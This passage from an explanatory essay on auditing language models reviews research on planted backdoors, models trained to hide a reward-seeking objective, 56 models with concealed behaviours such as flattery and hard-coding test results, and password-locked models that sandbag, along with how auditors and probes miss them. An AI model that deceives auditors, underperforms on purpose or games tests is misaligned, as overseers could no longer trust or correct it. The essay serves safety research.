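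In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) have the user question the model about random inputs instead of similar ones. Their example is a program that adds and subtracts numbers from 0 to 99, starting again from 0 after 99, and is wrong on a random 15% of questions. A user who needs 2 + 3 picks a random number, say 40. She asks for 2 + 40, which is 42, and for 3 − 40, which wraps round to 63. She then asks for 42 + 63, which wraps round to 5.

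The program may be wrong about 2 + 3, but the user never asks it that. The program answers all three of her questions correctly about 61% of the time (0.85³). If she repeats the procedure with new random numbers and takes the most common result, she will almost certainly be right.

The method works because sums are related to one another in a known way. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues extend it to models of quantities that follow simple enough rules, such as being close to a weighted sum of the inputs. Their guarantee depends on the quantity following such a rule, but not on the supplier being honest. Nobody knows a rule like this connecting X-rays with fractures, so a hospital couldn't yet use the method on its fracture program.

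### Three teams in four

Language models are far larger than the networks in the second proof, and nobody has shown that their flaws are undetectable in this sense. Experiments can test whether auditors find them. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave when the input contained a planted trigger, and the behaviour persisted through safety training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes could detect the misbehaviour from the models' activations. That result is now mainly of historical interest, because researchers have since made auditors work blind, trained models to conceal their flaws, and found that some methods of planting a flaw make it unusually easy to detect from the model's internals.

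In 2025 Marks and colleagues ran a blind trial known as an auditing game. They trained a language model to seek high scores from the reward models that rate answers during training, and then to hide this objective. Three of four auditing teams found the objective. The auditors' methods included sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into features that people can interpret, and getting the model to write the user's next message, which may reveal information it hides in its own replies.

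Three successes in four suggest a detection rate of 75%, but the true rate could be very different. The usual exact method looks for the lowest rate d that would produce at least three successes in 2.5% of such trials, and the highest that would produce no more than three in 2.5%:

4d³(1 − d) + d⁴ = 0.025, which gives d = 0.194,

1 − d⁴ = 0.025, which gives d = 0.994.

The 95% interval therefore runs from about 19% to 99%. Suppose, as before, that 100 of every 1,000 systems have a flaw and that sound systems always pass:

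| Detection rate | Flawed systems that pass | Chance of a flaw after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 19.4% (low end) | 81 | 8.2% |
| 75% (observed) | 25 | 2.7% |
| 99.4% (high end) | 0.6 | 0.07% |

With Kaur's loss ratio of 100, a company should hold the system back at the low end, where a pass barely changes the initial estimate of 10%, and release it at the high end, where a pass makes a flaw very unlikely. The company can't tell from the trial which case it is in.

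Even this interval may be too narrow for a company with a different system, because all four teams examined the same model. At best, the trial estimates how often teams like these would find that particular flaw. Pooling teams with different tools also hides how much the tools affected the results.

Kaur's rule requires a detection rate above 91% in this example. To show that with 95% confidence, auditors would have to catch 32 out of 32 flawed models (0.91³² is just under 5%), and the models would need a variety of flaws like those that worry the company.

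### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Human auditors can't repeat an audit fairly once they know the hidden behaviour, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent, which can start each audit with no knowledge of earlier ones. They trained copies of the language model Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour in two ways, from conversations that demonstrate it and from documents that describe it. They also trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one more effective than the other, which made 56 models in all.

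The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, audited every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and it finished each audit with ten guesses. An audit succeeded if at least one guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Audits that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| A second AI model writes varied texts for the audited model to continue | 58.0% |
| A second AI model sets up varied conversations in which the audited model writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
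| A second AI model writes varied openings for the audited model's answers | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't look inside the model. Without the second AI model to supply variety, they did no better than ordinary chat. The agent often ignored them. When it could choose the opening words of the model's answer, it tended to choose words the model would probably have used anyway.

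Tools that read or change activations helped only with the easier models. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average when the behaviour came from documents and the training against confession was weaker. With the stronger training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. The attempt to make models more honest produced some false confessions, which wasted the agent's time.

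The right tool made a large difference for some behaviours. One model was sceptical of AI regulation but not of other regulation, and ordinary chat revealed this in 1 of 16 audits. Sparse autoencoders raised the figure to 8, and a tool that describes activations in words raised it to 14. But a good clue is not always enough. In a model that cheats on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code, sparse autoencoders pointed to the format of such problems, but the agent still asked general questions about puzzles and code.

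The agent's success depended as much on how the researchers planted a behaviour as on which tool it used. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of the easiest kind of model and 22.2% of audits of the hardest.

These figures are less precise than 896 audits per tool would normally give, because the audits cover only 14 behaviours in one underlying model. If the audits were independent, the margin of error on the best tool's 58% would be about three points. If the agent always found a given behaviour or always missed it, the evidence would be worth only 14 trials, and eight successes in 14 are compatible with any rate from 29% to 82%. The actual uncertainty is somewhere between these extremes, since results did vary within a behaviour. All 56 models also have a hidden flaw, so the experiment can't show how often the agent would report a flaw in a sound model.

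### Models that underperform on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute's games included models with no hidden flaw. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team of researchers prepared five models. Two of them "sandbagged", or deliberately underperformed, by hiding some of their abilities unless the input contained a password. The organisers could use the password to confirm that the abilities were there. The red team also gave some models harmless oddities to attract suspicion.

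A blue team of three or four people had to identify which models were underperforming and on which tasks. They had 160 person-hours for the first phase, in which they could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. In the second phase they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. Nobody told them their results between the phases.

| Model | What it really was | Blue team's suspicion, first phase | Second phase |
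|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Sound, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Sound, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Sound, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it recommended releasing only Cedar. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its confidence, because to win it had to report at least 90% suspicion of a flawed model.

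Reading transcripts led to many of the wrong judgments. An AI agent examining Baobab thought its score of 49.9% on a science test was suspiciously close to half, as if the model had aimed for it. The blue team suspected Yew because they expected a model of its apparent size to do better. Cedar, which the red team had trained to imitate a weaker model, made the same sort of mistakes as that model, so its transcripts didn't reveal the flaw. Trying different prompts was no more reliable, since many of them improved the sound models as much as the flawed ones.

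Deception probes pointed to Cedar, but Baobab's and Oak's double negatives also set them off, and the blue team didn't trust the probes enough to act on them. The most useful method was training a model on a single correct answer to a task. This fully restored Cedar's hidden abilities. The blue team ran out of time to try it on Oak, but the researchers later found that it raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by 35 percentage points. These results support Hubinger's view that hidden abilities are hard to protect from training.

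Training was better at removing underperformance than at detecting it. It also raised Baobab's score on the science test by ten points, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. As with the backdoors, evaluators who only want to measure what a model can do may not need to know whether it was holding back. Evaluators who want to know whether a model is deceiving them still need to detect it.

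The blue team caught one of the two flawed models in each phase, which is compatible with almost any detection rate (the 95% interval is 1.3% to 98.7%). It also accused all three sound models in the first phase and two of them in the second. In the second phase, half of the flawed models and a third of the sound ones passed. If those rates held generally, a pass would raise a 10% chance of a flaw to 14%, but five models are far too few to support that conclusion. Taylor and colleagues say they can't estimate detection rates from their games. In an earlier practice game with simpler models, the blue team made no false accusations.

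### Whether planted flaws resemble real ones

Researchers plant flaws in models so that they know what a check should find. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) notes that when flaws arise naturally, the right answer is often unknown and other differences between models are hard to control. But if planting a flaw makes it easier or harder to find, the detection rate for planted flaws is a poor guide to the rate for other flaws.

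There is good evidence that examining a model's activations can make it easier to find out what the model was trained to do. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared the activations of 33 finetuned models with those of the models they were made from. The differences revealed the subject of the extra training, even when the models were reading unrelated web pages. For a model trained to love cats, the differences translated into words such as "cat" and "kitty". An AI agent given this information identified the broad aim of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models. Mixing ordinary text into the training removed most of the traces, though in some cases the model then learned the intended behaviour less well.

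Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training method affects how easily a planted behaviour can be detected from a model's internals. (A "model organism" is a model with a planted behaviour.) They made 61 small models with harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines whenever the conversation turned to military matters. They trained models with the same quirk to show it about equally often, but it was much easier to detect from the internals of some than others. Quirks worked into the original training data were often harder to detect than quirks added later, and quirks learned by imitating another model were generally harder still. If real flaws resemble these harder cases, detection rates for the usual kind of planted flaw overstate how often checks would find real ones.

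A planted flaw can also be harder to find than a real one. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models didn't need to reason about it. A model without that training might have to work out when to hold back and how to do so convincingly, and a monitor could read that reasoning. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) add in *How to train your model organism* that narrow training can damage a model in ways that hinder an audit. Some models trained to answer only yes or no when deciding whether to buy a car could no longer give any reason for the decision. Among 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models, a simple tool for inspecting a model's internals also revealed the quirk more clearly in those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). The 19 models have only three different quirks among them, so the correlation is weak evidence, but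 it suggests that unrealistic training doesn't always help the auditor.

The dispute matters less when the worry is a dishonest supplier, who would plant the flaw on purpose, as the red team did. In that case, the blue team's failures are direct evidence that a supplier could fool auditors who have similar tools and time. The dispute matters most for flaws that training produces by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues advise testing tools on many kinds of planted flaw, since nobody knows which kind will most resemble the flaws in future models.

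Trials that pair every flawed model with a sound one that has had similar training could narrow the disagreement, because auditors couldn't succeed just by noticing that a model has been retrained. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) has such pairs for five behaviours, including giving advice that ignores a danger the user has mentioned. The sound model in each pair learned from the same prompts as the flawed one, but with good answers. A blind trial with enough pairs would measure false accusations as well as detections.

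Researchers could also plant the same flaw by several methods and check how closely each resulting model resembles an ordinary one. Wang and colleagues measure whether a model keeps its knowledge and its ability to converse, and whether its reasoning and activations still look like those of the original. They have made medical models with flaws that a hospital's system might pick up from its data, such as being too ready to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women. If auditors found such a flaw equally often whichever way it was planted, there would be less reason to worry about the method.

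The most direct trial would mix planted flaws with flaws that arose in ordinary training and that developers later confirmed, such as the calculator hacking in GPT-5.1. Auditors who had never heard of any of these flaws would examine the old models. If they found 60% of the planted flaws and 40% of the natural ones, researchers would need about 97 of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and that many natural flaws would be hard to collect. The natural flaws would also probably be easier to find than those still hidden in models now in use, because somebody had already found them.
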